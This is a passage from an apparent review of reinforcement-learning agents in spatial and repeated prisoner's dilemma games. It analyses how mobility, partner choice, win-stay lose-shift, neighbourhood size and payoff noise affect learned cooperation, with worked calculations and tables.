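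Mangold and colleagues attribute this to agents with no neighbours, which earn nothing whatever they do. Such an agent's table starts with zeros and never changes, so it chooses at random and cooperates half the time. This explanation is simpler than protection by distance, in which a defector on a sparse lattice has fewer cooperators to exploit. If ρ is the share of occupied sites, an agent has no neighbours with probability (1 − ρ)⁴. It belongs to an isolated pair, two agents whose only neighbours are each other, with probability 4ρ(1 − ρ)⁶.

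| Share of sites occupied | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with no neighbours | 66% | 24% | 6% | 3% |
| Agents in isolated pairs | 21% | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| Cooperation level due to agents with no neighbours | 33% | 12% | 3% | 1% |

At a density of 0.1, 87% of agents are alone or in a pair, so they cannot belong to a larger cluster. Random choice by the lone agents is enough to give a cooperation level of 33%, and the pairs may add to this through coupling between stale values. At a density of 0.5, isolation explains only about three percentage points of cooperation. However, agents at this density have two neighbours on average instead of four, which halves what they gain by defecting if the same share of neighbours cooperates. Reporting cooperation separately by number of neighbours would show how much of the increase remains after accounting for these effects.

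Mangold and colleagues then gave the agents a third action, moving to a random empty site next to them. An attempt succeeded with probability p_d, the mobility rate, and the agent then played at its new site. If the attempt failed, the agent skipped its turn. At b = 1.4, cooperation varied little and was lowest where agents could rarely move, either because p_d was near zero or because the lattice was almost full. In models of copiers, some movement usually promotes cooperation, and slow movement can work particularly well because it lets clusters hold together. Slow movement did not help these learners in the same way.

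### When copying is one of the actions

Clusters did appear once Mangold and colleagues replaced the actions "cooperate" and "defect" with "copy the best", in which an agent copies the last behaviour of its highest-earning neighbour. The agents now had to learn when to copy and when to move. The learning rate and discount factor stayed the same, but the exploration rate rose from 0.02 to 0.15.

Cooperation disappeared at almost every density and mobility rate, except for a peak among slow-moving agents when about 59% of the sites were occupied. This is close to the lattice's percolation threshold of 59.3%, the density at which occupied sites first form a connected group that spans the lattice. Below the threshold, the agents form separate groups. Just above it, most belong to one large group that is thin and full of holes, so a defector touches few cooperators at once. The peak moved closer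 to the threshold as the agents became slower.

To show how movement affects clusters, Mangold and colleagues started some runs at the threshold with cooperators and defectors in stripes. With p_d = 1, the agents turned to defection within about 110 steps. With p_d = 0.01, clusters of cooperators were still resisting defectors after 100,000 steps. By then, agents in cooperative clusters mostly chose to copy, while defectors mostly chose to move, which brought them into contact with new cooperators. A defector that reached a cluster earned more than the cooperators around it, and they copied it.

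These clusters protect cooperators as they do in the imitation models, because copying the best neighbour makes an agent's decision depend on its neighbours' payoffs again. Agents can switch between cooperating and defecting only by copying, so cooperation can die out for good, as it can among pure copiers. Mangold and colleagues note that the curve resembles one from a 2007 model by Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, in which agents copied their best neighbour without learning. Learning determines which agents copy and which move, but imitation still maintains the clusters.

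The last version added another action, "persist", in which an agent changes neither its behaviour nor its place. The peaks became higher, and cooperation now appeared among slow agents at densities just below the threshold. Agents that could not move behaved as before. In snapshots of the lattice, persistent agents surrounded copying agents inside the cooperative clusters. Mangold and colleagues call this a symbiosis. The persistent agents form a barrier, so the copiers see fewer successful defectors to imitate, and the persistent agents earn more inside a cluster than they would alone or next to defectors.

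The snapshots fit this account, but they do not rule out a simpler one. Adding "persist" gives agents an alternative to copying and moving, so they probably do both less often. Less copying slows the spread of defection through a cluster, and with less movement, fewer defectors reach its edge. Making agents skip some turns at random, rather than learn when to persist, would show whether the barrier itself matters.

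### Choosing partners

Agents that can move away from defectors have another way to interact mainly with cooperators. In *Q-learning-based migration leading to spontaneous emergence of segregation* (He, Geng and colleagues), players in a mobile prisoner's dilemma learn when to migrate, and the population becomes segregated. When agents learn both how to act and where to go, it is hard to tell which kind of learning produces the grouping. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) avoids this difficulty in a related game by fixing each agent's social type, so that agents learn only how to move.

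Ren and Zeng, in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), kept 900 agents in fixed places but let them refuse to play. Each agent had two neural networks that estimated the values a Q-table would otherwise hold. It used one to choose between cooperation and defection, and the other to choose which of its four neighbours to play against. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. The game used the payoffs of the weak prisoner's dilemma, and the networks took the actions of the last four rounds as input.

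At b = 1.20, the cooperation level reached 0.987 after an initial fall. In the first ten training episodes, neighbouring cooperators played each other in 77% of possible games and neighbouring defectors in only 45%. At the end, cooperators earned 3.52 on average and defectors 1.44. Because agents can refuse to play, an agent that defects now may lose partners later, so a high discount factor can favour cooperation. But the effect was fragile, and at b = 1.26 the cooperation level was only 0.294.

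The agents also did not learn from their payoffs alone. Ren and Zeng defined the reward so as to imitate social learning. If m of an agent's four neighbours took the same action as the agent, its reward was

[(m + 1) × its own payoff − (4 − m) × the population's average payoff from the other action] / 5.

The payoff in this formula is a weighted average over recent rounds. Taking payoffs as steady, assuming that all four games go ahead, and using the average earnings above, the formula gives these rewards at b = 1.20:

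| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Payoff from defecting | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Reward for cooperating | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Reward for defecting | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.9 |

Defecting never gives a lower payoff than cooperating, but cooperating gives a higher reward when at least two neighbours cooperate. The reward therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination game, in which an agent does best by acting like its neighbours. Agents with this reward would tend to form clusters even if they could not choose partners. Ren and Zeng report that agents who learned only whether to cooperate did worse than those who also learned whom to play, so partner choice seems to help too. Even so, their clusters provide little evidence about agents that learn from game payoffs alone.

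Agents can also replace their partners permanently. In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) studied this using the strong game's payoffs on networks where most agents have few neighbours and a small number have very many. An agent that had cooperated while a neighbour defected could drop that neighbour and look for a partner with a record similar to its own. Each agent learned when to do this from the rewards it had accumulated since its last opportunity.

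When agents could rewire every round, cooperation exceeded 90% for most values of b up to about 0.18. It fell sharply when they could rewire only every 100 rounds, then partly recovered at 10,000 rounds if b was low. Learning when to leave helped most when opportunities to rewire were limited. When agents could rewire every round, those that dropped neighbours with a fixed probability of 0.1 and then sought out cooperators also came close to full cooperation, so grouping cooperators together was enough even if agents didn't learn how to do it.

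Weng and Lee also let their agents cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another, using a separate table of values for each. Every link then becomes a separate two-player game, and a pair can learn to cooperate without belonging to a cluster. This might explain the partial recovery when agents almost never changed partners, which Weng and Lee attribute to the slow accumulation of good relationships. Running the same agents with fixed partners would show how much cooperation the separate tables produce.

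### Separating clusters from other causes

Neighbours who respond to each other's actions often end up doing the same thing, so patches of cooperators will appear even if the patches don't protect their members. In Zheng and colleagues' model with neural-network learners, a higher discount factor enlarged cooperative clusters until everyone cooperated, while the temptation to defect had little influence. Network reciprocity should weaken as the temptation rises, so the clusters in that model look more like a consequence of far-sighted learning than the cause of the cooperation.

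Ezaki and Masuda shuffled the agents' positions, which removes lasting clusters but leaves each agent's learning rule intact. If cooperation survives the shuffling, clusters were not necessary. A fall in cooperation is harder to interpret, because shuffling also prevents agents from meeting the same neighbours again, which would weaken any cooperation based on reciprocity or on coupling between stale values. A population of fixed, mutual pairs would be a useful additional control, because the members of each pair meet repeatedly but have no other neighbours. If these pairs cooperate as much as agents on the lattice, repeated play is enough to explain the lattice agents' cooperation.

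A more direct test would begin with a fixed number of agents whose learned values favour cooperation. They would form a compact block among defectors in half the runs and be scattered in the other half. The agents would have the same tables and the same opportunities to meet their neighbours again in both arrangements, so if cooperation lasted longer in the block, that would show that grouping helps. Mangold and colleagues came close to this test with their striped starts, but they compared speeds of movement rather than arrangements.

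Assortment is more informative when researchers compare it with the amount that cooperators need. In a donation game, a cooperator's average earnings per neighbour are the benefit times the probability that its neighbour cooperates, minus the cost. A defector earns the benefit times the corresponding probability for its own neighbours. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors only if

assortment > cost / benefit.

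Clusters make cooperators better off than defectors only if assortment exceeds a minimum, which is 0.5 at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, about 0.17 at a ratio of 6, and about 0.09 in the strong game with b = 0.1. Assortment can also be negative, as in a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors. Assortment above the minimum would help copiers directly, but it is only a first step for a Q-learner, which does not compare its earnings with a defector's. Researchers would also need to show that assortment rises before cooperation does, since cooperation that spreads through reciprocity produces assortment too.

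Another test is to change the network while keeping the number of neighbours the same. On a square lattice, two agents that share one neighbour often share a second, which lets cooperators form compact blocks. A random network in which every agent has four neighbours has few such overlaps. If learners cooperate equally on both networks, compact clusters are not responsible for the cooperation. Leaving some lattice sites empty is a poor substitute for this test, because it changes the number of neighbours and also isolates some agents.

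Varying the number of neighbours separately gives a further clue. Among Ezaki and Masuda's Bush-Mosteller learners, fixed places gave less of an advantage when each learner had more neighbours. Ku and colleagues' Q-learners, by contrast, cooperated most with three or four neighbours. That pattern fits reciprocity better than protection by clusters, although links in the runs with fewer neighbours were not always mutual.

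## Learned reciprocity between neighbours

Agents that react to their neighbours' behaviour give those neighbours a reason to cooperate. If cooperating now makes a neighbour more likely to cooperate in the next round, an agent that values later payoffs can learn this from experience. Ku and colleagues explain the cooperation on their lattice this way. The explanation requires the same agents to keep meeting but doesn't require clusters, so the simplest case to study is a single pair of agents playing each other repeatedly.

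### Win-stay, lose-shift

The best-studied rule of this kind is win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that follows it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round, and defects if their choices differed. In the strong game, the agent therefore repeats an action that earned 1 or 1 + b and switches after earning 0 or −b, which is how the rule got its name.

Suppose two players follow the rule and have been cooperating, and one of them considers defecting once. With b = 0.1, its payoffs would be:

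| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects once, then follows the rule | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

If one player defects in round 1, both defect in round 2 because their last choices differed, then both cooperate in round 3 because their last choices matched. Defecting once therefore gains b immediately and loses 1 a round later, which is worth γ now, so it brings no net gain if γ ≥ b. After mutual defection, where the rule prescribes cooperation, a deviation brings the same gain and loss. After a mismatch, the rule prescribes defection, and an agent that cooperates instead loses b and delays the return to mutual cooperation. Deviating therefore brings no net gain in any situation if γ ≥ b. The same steps give γ ≥ b − 1 in the weak game.

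*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) concluded that two learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift if γ is large enough. The agents took turns learning, each against a fixed opponent until its values converged. Geng and colleagues have since worked out exact conditions for a rule to be stable when agents explore. They assign both agents the rule and calculate the long-run value of each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. The rule is stable if the action it prescribes has the higher value in all four cases, and learning then returns to the rule after a small disturbance.

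For a donation game with very rare exploration, their condition for win-stay, lose-shift is γ > cost / (benefit − cost). The strong game has a cost of b and a benefit of 1 + b, which gives γ > b again. The table puts the strong game's payoffs into their formulas:

| Rule followed by both agents | Stable when exploration is very rare | b = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | b = 0.1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | always | any γ | any γ |
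| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > b | γ > 0.102 | γ > 0.125 |
| Grim trigger | γ > b/(1 + b) | γ from 0.092 to 0.957 | γ from 0.106 to 0.717 |
| Tit-for-tat | never | never | never |
| Always cooperate | never | never | never |

Under grim trigger, an agent cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round, so one defection ends cooperation until both happen to cooperate in the same round while exploring. The discount factor γ has an upper limit because a very patient agent would rather cooperate on purpose while both are defecting, in case its partner explores cooperation in that round.

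Two learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies its partner's last move. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by b now and raises it by 1 + b in the next round, whatever happened before. A patient agent therefore does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither has a reason to keep copying. Once one agent cooperates unconditionally, the other does best to defect.

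Mutual defection is stable at every discount factor, so patience makes cooperation possible but does not ensure that agents reach it. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) separates whether cooperation is possible from whether agents reach it, and studies agents that learn at the same time instead of in turns. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, pairs that initially preferred defection in every situation moved to win-stay, lose-shift. But these agents were extremely patient (γ = 0.999) and began by choosing entirely at random, with exploration falling gradually to 0.01. The early exploration would have overwritten much of their initial preference.

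### What two learners reach

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the outcome for a pair of agents across the full range of α and γ. The agents played the strong game with b = 0.2 and saw both players' last moves, so each had a four-row table. Ding and colleagues discarded the first four million rounds, used a final exploration rate of 0.01 and averaged over 50 runs.

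The map has three regions. With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, the agents cooperated most of the time. After one agent defected alone, both usually defected once and then cooperated, as win-stay, lose-shift prescribes. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, they always defected. When both values were low, the agents alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperated less than in the first region. The two agents earned nearly the same everywhere except near the boundaries of the high-cooperation region, where one often exploited the other.

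The condition γ > b explains only part of this map. A discount factor of 0.9 easily satisfies it at b = 0.2, yet cooperation almost disappeared when the learning rate was also 0.9. The effect of one unlucky round suggests why. Suppose both agents follow win-stay, lose-shift with γ = 0.9. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Defecting is worth 1.2 now, nothing in the next round and 0.81 × 10 from then on, or 9.3 in total.

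Now the partner defects while exploring. The agent earns −0.2 and enters a situation worth 9, so this experience puts the value of cooperating at −0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.9. At α = 0.1 the agent's estimate falls from 10 to 9.79, which is still above 9.3. At α = 0.5 it falls to 8.95, and the agent now prefers to defect after mutual cooperation. In general, one such surprise leaves the preference intact only if

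α < (γ − b) / (1 + b + γ).

At b = 0.2 this limit is 0.33 for γ = 0.9 and 0.18 for γ = 0.5, and it reaches zero at γ = b. Several surprises close together could do the same damage at a lower learning rate, so the limit is only a rough guide. It still explains why cooperation needs both patience and slow learning, and why less patient agents must learn more slowly.

Win-stay, lose-shift is not stable when γ is below 0.2, so any cooperation in that range needs another explanation. Coupling between stale values is a likely one, since it doesn't require agents to be patient. It depends on them being slow to update the value of the action they use less.

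A low learning rate (α) and a high discount factor (γ) also favour cooperation in larger populations. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) reports this for groups that contribute to a shared pool, and *Emergence of cooperation* reports it for agents with reputations. At γ = 0.9, raising the learning rate took the agents with reputations from high cooperation to complete defection. But when *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* added reputation to the reward, cooperation peaked at an intermediate discount factor. The proposed reason is that expectations about the distant future outweigh the immediate benefit of a good reputation at the edges of clusters.

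### What each player sees

Win-stay, lose-shift requires an agent to know both its own last move and its partner's. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed half of this information by giving each player a table with only two rows. Pairs played the strong game with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

When each player saw only its partner's last move, cooperation was unstable even at low b. At b = 0.2, it did not emerge at any combination of α and γ. This fits the analysis of tit-for-tat. If a partner's choice depends only on the agent's last move, cooperating has the same long-run effect in every situation, so the agent has no reason to treat situations differently. Mutual defection is then the only pair of rules from which neither player would deviate.

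When each player saw only its own last move, mutual cooperation was stable up to about b = 0.22. Between 0.22 and about 0.32, pairs ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection depending on their starting values, and above 0.32 they always defected. These players cooperated more even though neither could observe the other.

Neither player's rule can depend on what the other did, so their cooperation cannot be reciprocity in the usual sense. If both tables were held fixed, defecting would always give a higher payoff, so the cooperation must come from the way the tables change, as in the coupling of stale values described earlier. Zheng, Ding and colleagues' account of how the cooperation begins supports this reading. In their account, both players have to explore cooperation in the same round to escape mutual defection, as with Compte's memoryless learners.

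In the last arrangement, both players saw the same player's last move, so one watched itself and the other watched its partner. Cooperation emerged about ten times faster than when each saw only its own move, but it kept collapsing and returning. At b = 0.2, the pair would cooperate in more than 80% of rounds for a long period. In that period, the player watching its partner sometimes defected while the partner kept cooperating, until the partner started defecting too. Each episode lowered the value the exploited player gave to resuming cooperation, and eventually both defected until they next explored cooperation at the same time.

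Demonstrating reciprocity in a pair of patient learners therefore requires knowing what the agents could see, as well as finding a high level of cooperation.

### From one neighbour to twelve

Ku and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 12 on a 50 × 50 lattice. Each agent's neighbours came from the four nearest sites first, then the four diagonal ones, then sites two steps away. Agents played the strong game with b = 0.1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and saw only how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. The main results are averages over 50 runs of two million rounds each.

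Cooperation rose with the number of neighbours, k, up to about three and then fell. The peak persisted across changes to both learning parameters, although there was hardly any cooperation at any k when γ was 0.7 or below. Models in which agents copy one another had already produced a similar curve through a different mechanism, in which large neighbourhoods break up the compact clusters that protect cooperators, so the curve's shape cannot identify the mechanism.

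The agents' preferences are better evidence of reciprocity. At every neighbourhood size, the share of agents that preferred to cooperate grew with the proportion of neighbours that had just cooperated. Agents with three neighbours were slightly more inclined to cooperate than the others in almost every situation. The preference for cooperation was strongest when nearly everyone had cooperated, but this was so rare in large neighbourhoods that it hardly affected the total.

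Ku and colleagues also measured how long agents kept to one action:

| Neighbours | Average spell of cooperation | Average spell of defection | Share of rounds with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | very long | about 2% |
| 2 | about 8 rounds | about 20 rounds | about 9% |
| 3 | about 6 rounds | about 15 rounds | not stated |
| 12 | 1 round | much longer | 14% |

The spells imply a cooperation level of roughly 30% with two or three neighbours. With twelve neighbours, half of the switches start a one-round spell of cooperation, which implies a level of about 7%. Even the highest level on this lattice is well below what patient pairs achieve.

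Ku and colleagues used a calculation that omits the spatial arrangement to test whether it matters. For each number s of cooperating neighbours, they took the share of agents in the simulations that preferred to cooperate. They then adjusted this share for exploration to get p(s), the probability that an agent with s cooperating neighbours cooperates.

One approximation assumes that each of an agent's k neighbours has the same number of cooperating neighbours, s, as the agent itself, and that they choose independently. Each neighbour then cooperates with probability p(s), so the agent's next value of s follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability p(s). Repeating this step until the distribution of s settles gives a predicted cooperation level.

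The prediction reproduces the rise and fall in cooperation with k, including the peak. This partly supports the view that cooperation does not need clusters. However, the calculation uses preferences that the agents had already learned on a lattice, so it cannot show that agents would learn to cooperate without one. It also fits worst at two, three and four neighbours, where cooperation is highest. Ku and colleagues attribute the error to correlations between neighbours, so some local structure exists in that range.

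They repeated the study on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Cooperation peaked among agents with four links, and hubs almost never cooperated. Agents that copy their neighbours produce the opposite pattern on such networks, with hubs sustaining cooperation. Many neighbours can copy a successful hub, but hubs lose this advantage when agents don't copy each other.

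### Why patience achieves less on a lattice

At b = 0.1, a pair can sustain win-stay, lose-shift with a discount factor just above 0.1, but Ku and colleagues' agents hardly cooperate even at 0.7. One reason is that they cannot follow this rule. Each agent's table records its neighbours' last moves but not its own, so the agent cannot tell whether its move matched theirs. Players also failed to sustain cooperation in the closest two-player case, where each saw only its partner's move.

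Adding the agent's own move to the state does not seem to be enough to produce cooperation, however. Sheng and colleagues included it, and their Q-learners still preferred defection in every state when they had no copying agents next to them. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a second obstacle to cooperation.

That obstacle is the small influence each agent has on its neighbours. In a pair, an agent's choice is everything the partner sees. On a lattice with k neighbours each, it is one of the k choices that a neighbour counts. Suppose a neighbour's probability of cooperating rises in equal steps as its own neighbours cooperate, and is higher by an amount r when all of them cooperate than when none do. One agent's cooperation then raises the probability by r/k. It costs b per neighbour now and returns γ(1 + b)r/k per neighbour in the next round,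 so it pays only if

γ > kb / [(1 + b)r].

At b = 0.1 this gives the following minimum discount factors:

| Neighbours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours respond fully (r = 1) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.73 | none is enough |
| Neighbours respond half as strongly (r = 0.5) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.73 | none is enough | none is enough |

With four neighbours and a response of about one half, the required patience is close to the level below which cooperation vanished in the simulations. The calculation includes only the next round, and responses that spread further and come back would lower the requirement somewhat. It also assumes that neighbours respond, although the analysis of tit-for-tat shows that learners may stop doing so. When Sheng and colleagues guaranteed responses by programming some agents to copy others' moves, Q-learners with at least two such neighbours preferred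 to cooperate in every situation.

Influence may also help explain why cooperation was so low with a single neighbour. If agents drew their neighbours separately, as Ku and colleagues' description suggests, an agent with one neighbour had only a one-in-four chance of being observed by that neighbour in return. The chance was three in four with three neighbours and 100% with four. Part of the rise in cooperation from one neighbour to three could therefore come from the larger share of mutual links rather than the extra information. Mutual links cannot explain all of it, because links in the scale-free networks are always mutual and cooperation there still rose between two links and four.

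### Too much information or too little practice

Ku and colleagues describe the decline beyond four neighbours as information overload, in which an agent faces more situations than it can learn to handle. The comparison with human attention is misleading because the program stores the agent's whole table exactly, which with twelve neighbours means 13 rows and 26 values. A larger table can cause difficulty only by spreading the agent's experience over more rows, leaving some of them undertrained. In their detailed explanation, Ku and colleagues likewise attribute the erratic behaviour in large neighbourhoods to incomplete learning.

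The effect of the learning rate, α, favours this simpler explanation. A higher α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. Faster learning would help if agents had too few experiences per row, because it gives each experience more weight. There would be no obvious reason for it to help if agents had too much information to cope with. In small neighbourhoods, agents get plenty of practice with every row, so a high α only makes them discard useful experience.

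Yet undertraining probably isn't the whole explanation either. If each of an agent's twelve neighbours cooperates 7% of the time, independently of the others, the agent sees four or fewer cooperators in 99.9% of rounds. Over two million rounds it sees exactly four about 13,000 times, and exploration alone makes it try its less-preferred action in more than 60 of those. Agents therefore get plenty of practice with the rows they normally use. Rows for seven or more cooperators come up fewer than ten times, but rows this rare barely affect the cooperation level directly. They could matter indirectly, if a chance rise in cooperation collapses because agents have never learned how to act among many cooperators.

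The learning-rate result may have another cause. A higher α makes all the values fluctuate more, so the value of defecting will more often dip below an outdated value of cooperating. The agent then cooperates, earns less, and goes back to defecting. That would produce single rounds of cooperation like those Ku and colleagues found with twelve neighbours.

If each agent has little influence, cooperation should decline in the same way even when learning is no harder. Geng and colleagues studied groups of k agents who contribute to a shared pool. The pool's multiplier is 2.8 when the environment is prosperous and 1.2 when it is degraded, and each defector makes degradation more likely. Agents see only the state of the environment, so their tables have two rows whatever the group size. At the discount factor of 0.999 used in the simulations, the formula allows stable cooperation only in groups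 of up to four. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger ones.

Ku and colleagues' model could be used to compare the two explanations directly. Grouping the number of cooperating neighbours into three broad classes would give every agent a three-row table at any k, but each agent would still have little influence on any one neighbour. If cooperation with twelve neighbours then recovered, the size of the table would have been the problem.

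These explanations don't fit the hubs well. Hubs have the largest tables, so they should be the most likely to be overloaded or undertrained, but they defect for very long periods with almost no switching, which looks like a settled preference. Weak influence doesn't explain this, because most of a hub's neighbours have few other links and should respond strongly to what the hub does. Hubs may learn more accurately. A hub's payoff is an average over many neighbours, so chance affects it less and the small advantage of defecting is easier to detect. If so, some of the cooperation among agents with three or four neighbours comes from noisy estimates rather than reciprocity.

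## Noise in payoffs and in learning updates

The hubs in those scale-free networks suggest that some agents cooperate because randomness makes their estimates of each action's value less accurate. If so, more randomness might increase cooperation. Researchers have tested this by adding random disturbances to the payoffs (payoff noise) and by varying the amount of randomness in the learning updates while keeping the payoffs exact. Both kinds of noise are separate from exploration.

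### Payoff noise among imitators

The idea that noise can help cooperators comes from models in which agents copy their neighbours. In 2006, Matjaž Perc found that cooperators on a lattice did best when the payoff noise was moderate. In *Evolutionary and dynamical coherence resonances in the pair approximated prisoner's dilemma game*, Perc and Marhl (2006) likened this to coherence resonance, an effect in physics in which a moderate amount of noise makes a system behave most regularly.

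Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions*, trace the optimum to the gaps between the payoffs. In the strong game, T exceeds R by b and P exceeds S by b, while R exceeds P by 1. If b is small, moderate noise often reverses the two small gaps, which give defectors their advantage. It rarely reverses the large gap, which makes mutual cooperation better than mutual defection. The table shows how often this happens at b = 0.02 with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise added separately to each payoff:

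| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that R exceeds T | 8% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Chance that P exceeds R | 0% | 0% | 8% | 36% |

Noise of about 0.1 nearly hides the defectors' payoff advantage, and much stronger noise also hides the benefit of mutual cooperation. The chance that noise reverses a payoff comparison never exceeds one half, so noise does not make cooperation the better action on average. Cooperators gain because agents that copy others also compare cooperators in clusters with defectors among other defectors, and moderate noise does not hide the cooperators' higher payoff in that comparison.

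Perc and Szolnoki argue this but do not simulate it. They simulate six competing species on a lattice, with noise in the probability that one species displaces another. Noise helped the weaker alliance of species when the two relevant gaps differed greatly (0.99 and 0.09) and had no effect when they were similar (0.1 and 0.065). The effect was stronger with three neighbours per site than with six, and a calculation that ignored spatial arrangement did not reproduce it.

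Most such models use Gaussian noise. *Strategy equilibrium in dilemma games with off-diagonal payoff perturbations*, a 2020 study of imitators, justifies this by the central limit theorem, under which many small independent disturbances add up to a bell curve. The theorem does not apply if single disturbances can be enormous. Their sums then tend towards other stable distributions, a family with an index m between 0 and 2 that includes the Gaussian at m = 2. Noise with a lower m, usually called Lévy noise, includes occasional jumps far larger than its typical size. At m = 1 it is called Cauchy noise, and its jumps are so large that it has no mean.

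Perc compared these distributions among imitators in 2007. Gaussian noise promoted cooperation best at every temptation level, and the benefit shrank steadily as extreme events became more frequent. Reversed payoff rankings also explain this result. At b = 0.02, Gaussian and Cauchy noise with a scale of 0.1 (a standard deviation of 0.14 for Gaussian noise) each put R above T in 46 to 47% of comparisons. But Cauchy noise also puts P above R in 6% of comparisons, which Gaussian noise almost never does.

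Noise can also help cooperators by affecting some payoffs more than others. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) analyses a population divided into groups, where selection favours cooperation if the payoff between two defectors varies enough and the other payoffs hardly vary. Moderate variance in that payoff lets a single cooperator take over the population more often than it would by chance alone. Cooperators take over more often than defectors do only if the variance is larger.

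### Lévy noise among Q-learners

Perc's ranking of Lévy and Gaussian noise seems to reverse when players learn by reinforcement. In *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) added noise to each player's payoff matrix and let the players learn by Q-learning with a self-regarding state. Lévy noise raised cooperation more than Gaussian noise did. Their abstract gives this ranking but not the cooperation levels, noise strengths or range of temptations.

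In the Q-table row for agents that had just defected, the value of cooperating rose well above the value of defecting under Lévy noise, but not under Gaussian noise or without noise. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the rise to noise accumulating through Q-learning's repeated updates.

The paper has 80 citations in Scopus. Zheng and colleagues repeat its finding in their review but don't mention an independent replication. They write that the effect is absent under Gaussian noise, which is easy to misread. The advantage in the values was absent, but the claim about cooperation is only that Lévy noise raised it more than Gaussian noise did.

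### How much noise reaches the values

If the agent ignores the future (γ = 0), the update rule makes each Q-value a weighted average of the payoffs from past uses of that action. The latest payoff has weight α, and the payoff from k uses earlier has weight α(1 − α)^k. At α = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, adding up to 1.

Stable distributions make the noise in such an average easy to calculate. Multiplying a noise term by a weight multiplies its scale by that weight. When independent terms are added, their scales combine as

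(total scale)^m = (scale 1)^m + (scale 2)^m + …

With the weights above, the noise in the value has the scale of the payoff noise multiplied by

α / [1 − (1 − α)^m]^(1/m).

This factor is below 1 for any m above 1, so a short-sighted learner reduces the noise by averaging. Averaging reduces Lévy noise less than Gaussian noise, and it does not reduce Cauchy noise at all, because a single huge jump can outweigh all the other payoffs in the average.

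The max term changes this. An agent that keeps defecting always returns to the row for "defected", where the best entry is usually the one it is updating. The update then becomes

Q ← [1 − α(1 − γ)] Q + απ,

so the old value fades at a rate of α(1 − γ) instead of α. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update removes only 1% of the old value but still adds 10% of the new payoff. The weights now add up to 10, and the factor becomes α / (1 − [1 − α(1 − γ)]^m)^(1/m):

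| Type of noise | α = 0.01, γ = 0 | α = 0.1, γ = 0 | α = 0.5, γ = 0 | α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (m = 2) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Lévy (m = 1.5) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| Cauchy (m = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Patient learners therefore accumulate noise, and far more of it when the noise has extreme jumps. Patience also makes the values of both actions about ten times larger, but it doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them. If an agent expects to defect in the next round whatever it does now, the value of defecting is still higher than that of cooperating by only b per neighbour. The noise grows relative to that gap, so a patient learner confuses the two actions more easily.

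### Why cooperation should gain

More noise in the values explains why learners make more mistakes, but not why the mistakes should favour cooperation. To isolate the effect, suppose an agent ignores the future, learns at α = 0.1, and earns 0.1 more on average by defecting. If it updates both values equally often, the chance that cooperating has the higher value at any moment is:

| Scale of the payoff noise | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
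|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 1.5% | 41% |
| Cauchy noise | 6% | 35% | 48% |

This reproduces the order that Wang, Jia and colleagues found, and Cauchy noise has by far the larger effect when the noise is weak or moderate. But the chance approaches one half and never exceeds it, and a population of completely confused learners would cooperate half the time. Noise could therefore raise the cooperation level from near zero to almost 50% without giving any agent a reason to cooperate. Only a level above 50% would need a further explanation.

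Real learners update the value of the action they are using more often than the value of the other action, so an underestimate can last much longer than an overestimate. Suppose γ = 0, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and an agent receives a payoff 50 below normal. The value of the action it used falls by 5, and the agent switches to the other action. It then tries the first action only about once in 200 rounds. The value needs 38 updates to come within 0.1 of its old level, which takes about 7,600 rounds. After a payoff 50 above normal, the agent keeps using the action, and its value comes within 0.1 of its old level in about 38 rounds.

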